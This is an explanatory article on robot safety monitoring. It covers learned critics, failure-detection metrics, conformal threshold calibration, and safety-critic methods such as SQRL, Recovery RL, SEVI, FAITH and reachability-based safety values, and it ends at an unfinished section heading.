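# Learned Critics as Runtime Monitors for Robot Policies

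## What a critic is, and what a runtime monitor has to do

A robot policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its next action. Engineers train policies from human demonstrations or by trial and error, and a good policy can fold cloth or stack blocks without hand-written rules for either task. It can also fail, and its output usually doesn't show when a failure begins. A runtime monitor is a second component that checks the policy's behavior during deployment. If the execution appears to be going wrong, the monitor raises an alarm, blocks the next action or triggers a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

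Many monitors are learned functions too. They take the robot's current state, sometimes along with the policy's proposed action, and return a score. Roboticists sometimes call such a function a critic, a term from reinforcement learning. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces the practice in machine vision to the years before deep learning, when researchers trained "evaluator" classifiers to predict whether a human pose estimator had got an image wrong. A later system of this kind used a small drone's camera images to predict when the drone's navigation would fail.

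### Actor, critic and the temporal-difference update

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Actor-critic methods learn two functions. The actor is the policy, π, which picks the action, and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) dates this design to 1983, when Barto and colleagues used a two-part learner to balance a pole.

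Value functions come in two forms. V(s) is the total future reward that the policy collects on average from state s, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) is the same average when the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

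A critic could learn by waiting for the end of each attempt and recording the total reward, but those totals vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. Temporal-difference learning works from single steps instead. The critic predicts V(s), the robot acts, collects reward r and lands in a new state s′, and the critic predicts again. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

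The critic then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate, V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is the critic's learning rate. The actor changes its parameters by βδ∇log π(a|s), where β is the actor's learning rate. This makes the action a more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. Both updates can use δ because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it is a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

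Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for placing a cup on a shelf and 0 for any other step, with γ = 0.9. The critic values the current state at 0.60. The actor gives each of two grasps a probability of 50% and picks the first. The cup tilts, the arm earns no reward, and the critic values the new state at 0.40. So δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.24. With a critic step size of η = 0.5, the value of the earlier state drops from 0.60 to 0.48. Suppose the actor stores one preference per grasp and converts the two into probabilities with a softmax. With an actor step size of β = 0.1, the probability of the first grasp drops from 50% to about 49.4%. The critic's step size is larger by design, because the first convergence proof for actor-critic methods with function approximation, by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000, requires the critic to learn much faster than the actor.

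V and Q describe one particular policy, so a critic that was accurate may become wrong when the policy changes. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an inaccurate critic biases the actor's updates. That text lists a "safety critic" among the common types, a V or Q function that estimates future cost instead of reward.

If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and γ = 1, then V(s) is exactly the probability that the policy succeeds from s, so a monitor can use 1 − V(s) as a failure score.

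### How far the analogy goes

*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that people sometimes call runtime monitors "critics" of the policy, by analogy with actor-critic learning. The survey sorts robot safety measures into those used before deployment, between deployment and an accident, and after an accident, and it puts monitors in the second group. Its examples include a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, which recognises when food has changed state in a cooking robot's pan. Another vision-language model writes small programs that check constraints during execution. The other examples are a video-prediction model that assigns a likelihood to what the camera sees and a failure classifier that learns from the moments when a human took over. Hardly any of these is a value function in the strict sense, but they all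 share the role of the critic in reinforcement learning, which is to score what another component does.

However, a critic's purpose in training is to improve the actor, and its errors on single steps do little harm if they average out over many thousands of updates. Once training ends, engineers normally keep the actor and discard the critic. A monitor is used after that point, and its errors can't average out in the same way. It must be right about the current rollout (one complete execution of the task), and early enough for a fallback to help. It also has no ground-truth labels to check against during deployment. Rahman and colleagues define run-time monitoring by this condition, and they describe its output as a trigger for handing control to a simpler and safer system, to a human operator or to a fail-safe mode.

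An average also can't serve as an alarm by itself. If V(s) is 0.7 and the rollout fails, the failure does not show that the estimate was wrong, because a value of 0.7 implies three failures in ten. A monitor has to either raise an alarm at 0.7 or stay silent, and value learning does not set the threshold for that decision.

Many current robot policies learn by imitation, without reward, so their training produces no critic that could be reused as a monitor. Developers have to build one afterwards from whatever data they have, which may be rollouts labeled as successes or failures, successful rollouts only, or records of human intervention.

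### Why imitation-trained policies fail silently

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. Human operators steer the robot through a task, engineers record paired observations and actions, and a network learns to reproduce the action from the observation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply this on a large scale. Engineers start with a network already trained on a broad range of images and text, then adapt it to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that VLAs remain highly sensitive to an object's shape and pose, to lighting, and to the phrasing of the instruction, and that they may fail abruptly and without clear warning.

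The training objective largely explains why the policy gives no warning when it is failing. The objective measures how closely the network's actions resemble the demonstrator's, not whether the task succeeds, so the trained network contains no estimate of success that an engineer could read. The network outputs an action for any image, even one unlike everything in its training data. A small error carries the robot to a state that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound.

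Most of these policies also output action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions, instead of one action at a time. The robot executes the first part of a chunk and then queries the policy again. If the controller runs 20 actions per second and executes 10 from each chunk, the policy gets a new observation only twice a second. A monitor that runs only when the policy does also gets no new observations during the half-second in between.

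Raw disagreement among sampled action chunks is a misleading sign of failure, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Modern imitation policies are often generative, meaning they draw each chunk at random from a learned distribution, because demonstrators solve the same task in different ways. In one of the paper's test tasks, a robot arm stacks three blocks and six arrangements are possible, so two sampled chunks can send the arm toward different blocks and both be fine.

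### Unusual, dangerous, or about to fail

Monitors check for different things, and papers do not always distinguish them. A monitor may check whether the current input is unusual compared with the training data, whether this policy tends to fail from the current state, or whether the proposed action will lead to failure. In the terms above, the last two correspond to V and Q, while the first has no counterpart in actor-critic learning.

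Unusual inputs are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed definition of the term. They also show why an unusual input need not cause a failure. In their example, a delivery drone's vision system overlooks a species of bird that was absent from its training images. A collision is unlikely if the bird is far away, but the drone may crash if the same system overlooks a nearby tree. Whether an error matters depends on the rest of the robot and on where it is at the time, and a measure of the image's strangeness accounts for neither. A network can also do badly on a rare input even when deployment data come from exactly the same distribution as the training data.

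Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the mismatch between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors in image classifiers. Using 27 sets of unfamiliar or altered images and two networks, they simulated a perfect OOD detector from the known labels, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even in the easiest case, where the unfamiliar images showed classes that the classifier had never learned, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's mistakes. It did worse on altered lighting, blur and deliberate attacks. It also rejected images that the classifier got right. In one of their illustrations, doubling the brightness of the images lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all of the brightened images would discard four correct answers for each wrong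 one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based landing, also treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a robot takes many steps and can often recover from a bad one, so novelty might predict failure less well in robotics. Experiments by Römer and colleagues suggest that this is the case. On five manipulation tasks, two of them with real robots, the researchers changed block sizes, target positions or the way a rope lay, and recorded which rollouts failed. A novelty detector that measured the distance to clusters of familiar images raised false alarms on 76% of the successful rollouts. Their own monitor combines a novelty score with a score for uncertainty in the actions. In its most sensitive configuration, where either score alone could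 trigger the alarm, it detected every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successes. When both scores had to be high to trigger the alarm, it detected 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successes.

A novelty score is still useful because it needs no examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. It is often the only option without such examples, though it is a poor substitute for a failure score when they are available.

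A state can look safe even when the policy's next action is likely to fail. Suppose a gripper hovers over a cup, and the policy samples a good action chunk 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The good chunk has a 95% chance of success and the bad one 25%, so the value of the state is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81. A monitor that scores only the state outputs 0.81 whichever chunk the policy has drawn. A monitor that scores the state and chunk together can output 0.25 for the bad chunk before the arm moves. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) argues for scoring proposed actions because an execution may look normal even when the next action will ruin it, and the camera shows the damage only after that action has begun. Scoring actions is harder to learn than scoring states alone, since the monitor must predict the effects of actions as well as recognize dangerous states.

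### Measuring a monitor

In a hypothetical set of nine rollouts of equal length, four fail and five succeed. The highest failure score in each failed rollout is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. In the successful ones it is 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. It catches three failures, after 20%, 50% and 80% of the rollout, misses the fourth, and raises one false alarm.

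| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Failed rollouts with an alarm, divided by all failed rollouts | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | Successful rollouts with an alarm, divided by all successful rollouts | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the detection rate and (1 − false-alarm rate) | 0.775 |
| AUROC | Share of failure–success pairs in which the failure has the higher score | 18/20 = 0.90 |
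| Normalised detection time | Time of the first alarm divided by rollout length, averaged over failures | 0.50 or 0.625 |
| Balanced time-weighted accuracy (bTWA) | Balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure earns 1 minus its normalised detection time | 0.59 |

AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't measure how well an alarm works at any particular threshold. It also doesn't measure how early a failure is detected. A score that just grows during the rollout can reach a high AUROC if failed rollouts run until the time limit and successful ones stop early. Römer and colleagues found a similar effect in scores that accumulate over the whole rollout. These scores detected failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer, and they detected them late.

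Detection time has two entries because there are two conventions for averaging it. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only, which gives 0.50. Liu and colleagues count each missed failure as 1, which gives 0.625. The choice can change which monitor looks faster. A monitor that caught only the first failure, at 20%, would score 0.20 under the first convention and 0.80 under the second. Detection time is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. The cluster-based novelty detector above had the best average detection time in its comparison, 0.09, because it flagged nearly everything almost immediately.

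Römer and colleagues proposed time-weighted accuracy to deal with this, and Liu and colleagues adopted it, under the name bTWA, as their main measure. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm, if it raises one at the first step of every rollout, or if it separates success from failure perfectly but only at the last step. The average bTWA of 0.65 that Römer and colleagues report for their best monitor is therefore a modest improvement on a monitor that does nothing useful, although the same monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.78.

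None of these measures account for how often the policy fails, which affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 rollouts, a monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes will catch 45 of the 50 failures and flag about 47 of the 950 successes. About half of its alarms are then false, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.925. If the policy improves until it fails only 1% of the time, about 85% of the same monitor's alarms will be false.

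Published tests rarely look like this, because researchers need failures to count. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated settings, the policy fails on 46.4% of rollouts. At that rate, about 94% of the same hypothetical monitor's alarms would be correct. On a reliable production robot, there should be many more false alarms for each correct one than in the benchmark.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per rollout, because the monitor scores the robot many times per rollout and one high score is enough to raise an alarm. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 100-step rollout has a 63% chance of at least one. Real scores are correlated from step to step, which lowers that figure, but a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm at any single step can still cause far too many over whole tasks.

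### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration is the standard way to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. "Split" means that the calibration rollouts are separate from those used to train the score. An engineer runs the policy until it has succeeded n times and records the highest failure score in each of those n rollouts. She then picks a tolerable false-alarm rate α, sorts the n numbers from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. During deployment, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the general method as outlier detection, with the guarantee that the chance of flagging a normal case is at most α. Using the highest score from each rollout makes this guarantee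 apply to the whole rollout rather than to each step separately.

With 19 successful rollouts and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. If nothing distinguishes the next successful rollout from those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is 1 in 20. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the underlying fact that the ranks are uniformly distributed whatever the distribution of the scores.

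A 5% bound on the false-alarm rate requires at least 19 rollouts. With 18, the formula sets the threshold at the nineteenth value in a list of 18, which doesn't exist, so the only threshold that meets the guarantee is one that never raises an alarm. Römer and colleagues had ten rollouts for each of their real-robot tasks, so the tightest bound they could guarantee was 1 in 11.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and if its 19 rollouts happen to have unusually low scores, her threshold will be too low. The chance that all 19 fall in the lower 90% of scores is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, so about one in seven monitors calibrated this way will have a true false-alarm rate above 10%. Calibrating on more rollouts reduces this risk.

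The bound depends on the condition "if nothing distinguishes the new one", which is technically called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same under every reordering of the data. Independent rollouts of one policy, on one robot, with starting conditions from one distribution, are exchangeable. Successive moments within a rollout are not exchangeable, which is another reason to calibrate on whole rollouts, although some monitors let the threshold vary during the task. A moved camera or a retrained policy can break exchangeability between calibration and deployment, in which case the bound no longer applies.

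Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues state that a similar bound on missed failures would require failure data, which their method does not use. A score of pure random noise, calibrated the same way, also raises false alarms on at most 5% of successful rollouts, and it catches about 5% of failures if failed rollouts last as long as successful ones.

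## Safety critics that veto a proposed action: SQRL and Recovery RL

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows which of them are dangerous. Two methods reduce the danger with a second network, a safety critic, which scores the risk of each proposed action before the robot executes it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which removes risky actions from the policy's options. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a separate recovery policy when the proposed action's risk score is too high. The idea is older than both papers, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2008 proposal for a learned safety function with a backup policy. Researchers were still using SQRL and Recovery RL as baselines in 2026.

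Both methods aim to prevent accidents during training, but the check on each action works the same way on a finished policy.

### The discounted-violation critic

A safety critic is a Q-function with a violation signal in place of the reward. The signal c is 1 in a state that breaks a constraint, for example because the robot has fallen or dropped an object, and 0 in any other state. The score of action a in state s is the expected discounted violation:

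Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀ is the signal in s and cₖ is the signal k steps later. Episodes end at the first violation, so at most one term is nonzero and the score lies between 0 and 1. An engineer only has to label violations, such as a fall, which is much easier than listing in advance every posture that leads to one.

The score obeys a Bellman equation, which ties each step to the next one:

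Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. If s is already a violation, the score is 1 and nothing later counts. Otherwise it is γ times the expected score one step on. Training is a temporal-difference update toward the right-hand side, which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies. Suppose the data contain a run that ends in a wall, γ is 0.9, and the policy would repeat the same actions. The critic learns a score of 1 for the collision, then 0.9 for the step before it, then 0.81 for the step before that, so the warning spreads backward from a single labeled state.

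If γ were 1, the score would be the probability that the policy ever commits a violation. A smaller γ also lowers the score the further away the violation is. At γ = 0.9, a certain failure ten steps away scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of failing now. No threshold can separate them, although only the first leaves time to respond. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the certain failure 11 steps ahead, which is 0.22 seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the warning to 119 steps, or about 2.4 seconds.

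Setting γ to 1, however, makes the critic block too many actions. A policy with a 1% chance of a violation at each step will commit at least one in about 95% of 300-step episodes, so the critic would score almost every early action near 0.95 and block them all. With γ = 0.9, the same policy would score about 0.09.

The threshold matters just as much. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares an SQRL-style critic with the exact safety value of a double integrator, a point that accelerates back and forth along a line. The critic largely captured the correct safe states, but how well it classified them depended heavily on the threshold.

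### SQRL: removing risky actions

SQRL first trains a policy and a safety critic together on an easier task, in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. The robot then learns a harder task with the critic already in place.

During practice, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on recent rollouts of the policy with its risky actions already removed, so the critic's scores reflect the behavior of that filtered policy. Data from all of training would include the reckless actions of the earliest policies, which would make even a cautious action look dangerous because a reckless one so often followed it. The robot also favors actions that score just under the threshold, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

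At each step of the harder task, SQRL samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk score is above the threshold, and picks from the rest according to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If every sample is above the threshold, it executes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

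All three test tasks were simulated. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer route. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practiced walking at 0.3 meters per second had to walk at 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than it had in practice. The baselines were four earlier safe-learning methods and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a safety critic.

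The SQRL agent fell into the lava in 1% of episodes while learning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. On the cube task, the SQRL agent dropped the cube least, but the SAC agent ended up better at rotating it, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to SQRL being too cautious. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 changed the agent's behavior as intended, from walking around the lava to taking the bridge.

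The paper also proves that every policy tried during the second phase stays within the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover every state and action the robot will meet later, and that each safe state has at least one safe action. Srinivasan and colleagues say they did not rely on these assumptions in the experiments.

### Recovery RL: handing over control

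SQRL also adds a safety penalty to the policy's training objective, so one network has to balance reward against safety. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) instead trains a task policy only to maximize reward and a separate recovery policy to minimize the safety critic's score.

Before the robot starts on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from a batch of recorded violations. A person can stage these under supervision, for example by steering a simulated agent into the walls of a maze, and the recordings don't need to show the task being done well. At run time, each step goes as follows:

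1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores that action in the current state.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot executes the action.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy.
5. The critic and both policies update on the result.

The last step needs a correction because, when the recovery policy acts, the record pairs its action with the outcome. The task policy would never learn what its own proposal led to and might keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the record with the task policy's proposed action. The task policy is then trained as if its dangerous proposal had moved the robot somewhere safer and earned whatever reward was available there.

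Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, including navigation from images and two manipulation tasks with a lot of contact. In one manipulation task, a gripper had to pull out a red block without toppling its neighbors, and the robot learned to nudge the block clear before grasping it. In simulation, Recovery RL traded successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. It was three times more efficient in physical trials, where a da Vinci Research Kit surgical robot had to avoid obstacles using images from an overhead camera. These ratios don't give an absolute accident rate, so a large improvement could still leave many violations.

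### Where the scores go wrong

A critic can only learn about dangers that appear in its data, which usually contain few violations. Intervention can make violations even rarer. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) compare this with a known problem in medicine, where doctors treat the sickest patients and successful treatment makes the illness look mild. If a recovery policy keeps preventing collisions near a wall, new data will show the robot close to the wall and unharmed. A critic that keeps training on this data may come to underestimate the danger.

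The network also scores actions unlike any in its training data, and those guesses look the same as its other scores. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested an SQRL-style critic under changed conditions. On a simulated task in which a robot pulls the middle block from a stack, the critic's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when the scene was altered. On a real USB-insertion task it fell from 0.70 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A later test against an exact simulator also found that safety critics rank candidate actions poorly.

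Finally, like any Q-function, the score applies to one particular policy. Suppose a mobile robot is driving toward a wall but could still brake in time. Its current action is dangerous only if the policy won't brake. In Recovery RL, the score applies to the task policy and recovery policy together. If the recovery policy gets better at rescuing the robot, the correct score for the same risky proposal falls, and the recovery policy takes over later.

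### Intervening when the critic is unsure

SEVI, from Shithil and Liu at Indiana University, addresses the second weakness. An ordinary critic outputs one number, so a risk of 0.2 learned from thousands of similar transitions looks the same as a 0.2 with no relevant data behind it. SEVI's evidential critic outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The predicted risk is m, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. The other three describe how well the data support that prediction, and the system combines them into a measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to missing data:

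uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

Higher values of ν and α mean more evidence and therefore less uncertainty. A term in the training loss penalizes strong evidence when the network's prediction is far from the target.

The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its own threshold. It learns in advance from human demonstrations (200 for the USB task) in which an operator steers the robot back to safety when it is close to failing. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn recovery by trial and error near something it might break.

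In the USB task, a Franka arm had to plug in a connector without touching restricted parts of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method trained on the real robot in three separate three-hour sessions. The baseline below combines an SQRL-style critic with the same recovery policy as SEVI, so only the critic and its takeover rule differ. Each cell shows the baseline's result, then SEVI's.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, familiar conditions | Balanced accuracy, changed conditions | Unsafe events during training | Final success rate |
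|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block plucking (simulated) | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.66, 0.80 | 220, 154 | 0.75, 0.81 |
| Nut transport (simulated) | 0.52, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.65 | 358, 310 | 0.61, 0.67 |
| USB insertion (real robot) | 0.70, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.74 | 35, 15 | 0.68, 0.83 |

The improvement seems to come almost entirely from the uncertainty threshold. When Shithil and Liu kept the evidential critic but let only predicted risk trigger a takeover, the USB task had 32 unsafe events and a success rate of 0.66, about the same as the baseline. Training several critics and using their disagreement to estimate uncertainty was less accurate on every task and took 8.2 milliseconds per decision on the USB task, compared with 2.6 for SEVI.

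SEVI still detected only 57% of unsafe USB trajectories when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. It also does little about the shortage of recorded violations, because setting its two thresholds required 50 failed rollouts as well as 50 successful ones.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A takeover discards the task policy's action completely, even when a small change would have made it safe. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to make that small change. Their filter takes the proposed action and outputs a corrected one, and its training loss is:

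‖a_exec − a_prop‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a_exec) + δ)

The first term penalizes any departure from the proposed action. The second penalizes corrected actions that the critic still scores as unsafe. A Q above 0 means harm, and δ is a safety margin. The weight λ grows during training until the safety term dominates. If the proposed action is safe, the ideal filter leaves it unchanged. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action and pushes the filter toward the least harmful one, so FAITH needs no separate recovery policy.

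FAITH's critic also assumes that a second network, the backup actor, will act from the next step onward. The backup actor learns to output the least harmful action in each state, so the score estimates the worst harm that remains under the best available behavior (a reachability value) and no longer depends on how careful the task policy is. The backup actor has to control the robot during some training runs to give the critic data on its actions. Without those runs, the share of safe episodes on a double integrator dropped from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs.

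The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of a region representing a person. While walking, it stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes with FAITH, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A conventional filter with a hand-designed safety rule was just as safe but had a lower reward. In a harder test, the robot was shoved at the start. It stayed clear in 85.45% of episodes with FAITH and 84.52% with the best conventional filter, a gap that could be chance if the two sets of episodes were independent. FAITH's reward was also clearly lower, because the robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. Zhang and colleagues showed both recovering and falling away on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid but report no safety statistics from it.

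FAITH trains the task policy with the filter in place, which may not be an option for a company that buys a finished policy. Chen and Nan assume a frozen policy that nobody can inspect or retrain. Their critic has one output for collision risk and another for milder danger, such as moving quickly toward a nearby obstacle. If the robot isn't moving toward an obstacle, the system allows the proposed action. If the robot is very close to one and the collision risk is high, a recovery network adds an emergency correction. Otherwise, the system searches for a safer action near the proposed one and uses it only if it lowers the predicted collision risk by a set margin.

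In a simulated task where an arm carries an object over a wall, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 94% to 13%, and task success rose from 90% to 95%. On a simulated reaching task, collisions fell from 70% of episodes to none. In the harder of two mazes, they fell less, from 65% to 41%. Interventions were frequent, with the wall task averaging about 16 small corrections and 11 emergency ones in an episode of about 66 steps.

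Chen and Nan also ran their own version of Recovery RL on the wall task, where its results depended heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it collided in only 6% of episodes but never completed the task, because the recovery policy took over and made no progress. At 0.8, it completed the task in 92% of episodes but collided in 97%. Recovery RL's designers might have tuned it better, and Chen and Nan trained only one copy of each system on this task. All their tests were in simulation, where the software supplies the exact distance to every obstacle.

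### An alarm needs a safe response

A critic must raise its alarm while the robot can still avoid the failure. Suppose a robot acts 50 times a second and needs half a second, or 25 steps, to stop. If its critic is trained on the task policy with γ = 0.9 and has a threshold of 0.3, it flags a collision that is certain under that policy only 11 steps ahead. Flagging the collision 25 steps ahead would require a threshold of about 0.07, which many harmless actions might also exceed.

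Sometimes no threshold helps, because the robot is already somewhere with no safe way out. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulates a drone that lands if its vision system fails. Landing is usually safe, but not on the busy road the drone has to cross. A baseline that planned its landing only after the failure had to land on the road. Earlier detection wouldn't have helped, because the drone was already over the road when its vision failed.

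The solution uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, executes the first action and plans again. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that must reach a safe state without using the vision system. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the robot has already taken the first action of a working fallback. In the simulation, the drone slowed down and stayed within reach of a landing spot on the near side, crossing only once it had a plan that could reach the far side.

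The drone examples assumed a perfect monitor. For a more realistic test, Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera, with a vision network trained only on clear mornings. The monitor raised an alarm when images differed too much from the training data, and the fallback was to brake. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on runs in which the vision system had failed, so the guarantee limits missed failures rather than false alarms. A 5% limit requires at least 20 such failures. With 100 calibration runs and a 10% limit, they observed no runway departures, and over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

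The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of how the robot moves, limits on disturbances such as wind, and some sensors that remain accurate when the vision system fails. Recovery RL is designed for tasks where engineers often can't write such a model, including manipulation from camera images. In these tasks, the robot has to learn from data when to hand over control and how to recover, with no guarantee for either.

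## Critics that compute whether failure can still be avoided: Agile But Safe and latent safety filters

SQRL and Recovery RL estimate how likely one particular policy is to fail. A critic can instead estimate whether any future actions by the robot could still prevent failure. FAITH's critic is of this kind because it assumes that a backup actor takes over at the next step. The approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that finds every state from which a system will fail no matter what it does. Control engineers traditionally calculate this set on a grid of states, which requires equations for the robot's motion and computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate the calculation for a running four-legged robot or an arm that relies on camera images, but the approximation loses the original method's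 safety guarantee.

### The safety value

The calculation starts with a margin l(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For a robot near a wall, l(s) can be the distance to the wall. If the robot follows some plan from state s, the smallest margin along the way measures how close that plan comes to failure. The safety value is the smallest margin under the best available plan:

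V(s) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ) )

A positive V(s) means the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely, while a negative V(s) means it will eventually fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Temporal-difference learning needs a version of this that links one step to the next. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. The robot can't change its current margin, so the best action is the one that leads to the next state s′ with the highest value:

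V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Unfortunately, more than one function satisfies this equation. If l never falls below −1, for instance, a network that outputs −1 in every state satisfies it perfectly and is useless. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore use a discounted version that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

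V(s) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min( l(s), max over a of V(s′) )

The new term acts as if the episode might end at any step with probability 1 − γ, leaving the robot with its current margin. When γ is below 1, each exact update shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single value function. That function approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

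Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 4/8 = 0.5 m. If it is 1.2 m away and brakes immediately, it stops 0.7 m short of the wall, so V = 0.7. If it is 0.3 m away, the margin l is still positive, but the robot would need another 0.2 m to stop, so V = −0.2. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable failure is 0.5 m from the wall at this speed, and would be 2 m from it at 4 m/s.

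Discounting moves this boundary too close to the wall. If the robot acts ten times a second and γ is 0.9, the discounted value reaches zero about 0.40 m from the wall, so a robot at 0.45 m counts as safe although it is certain to crash. With γ = 0.99, the boundary is at 0.49 m. This is a reason to keep γ close to 1 and to intervene at a small positive value instead of zero. A positive threshold also leaves room for numerical errors and delays.

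Suppose the policy in this example never brakes. At γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, a critic that estimates discounted failure probability, like SQRL's, flags the collision 11 steps ahead, when the robot is 2.2 m from the wall. A filter based on the safety value lets the robot continue until it is 0.6 m away. V is still 0.1 there, but one more step at full speed would take the robot to 0.4 m, where V is −0.1, so the filter has to brake at 0.6 m. This is why such filters usually evaluate the state that the proposed action leads to, not just the current one.

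The safety value therefore interferes less with the policy, and its threshold has a physical meaning, here the spare distance in meters. However, the value is based on the worst moment of the best plan and doesn't account for chance. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, the stopping distance doubles to 1 m, and a value computed for a dry floor would trigger the brakes too late. A failure probability learned on floors that are sometimes wet would at least include those crashes in its average.

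### Agile But Safe: when a running robot should hand over

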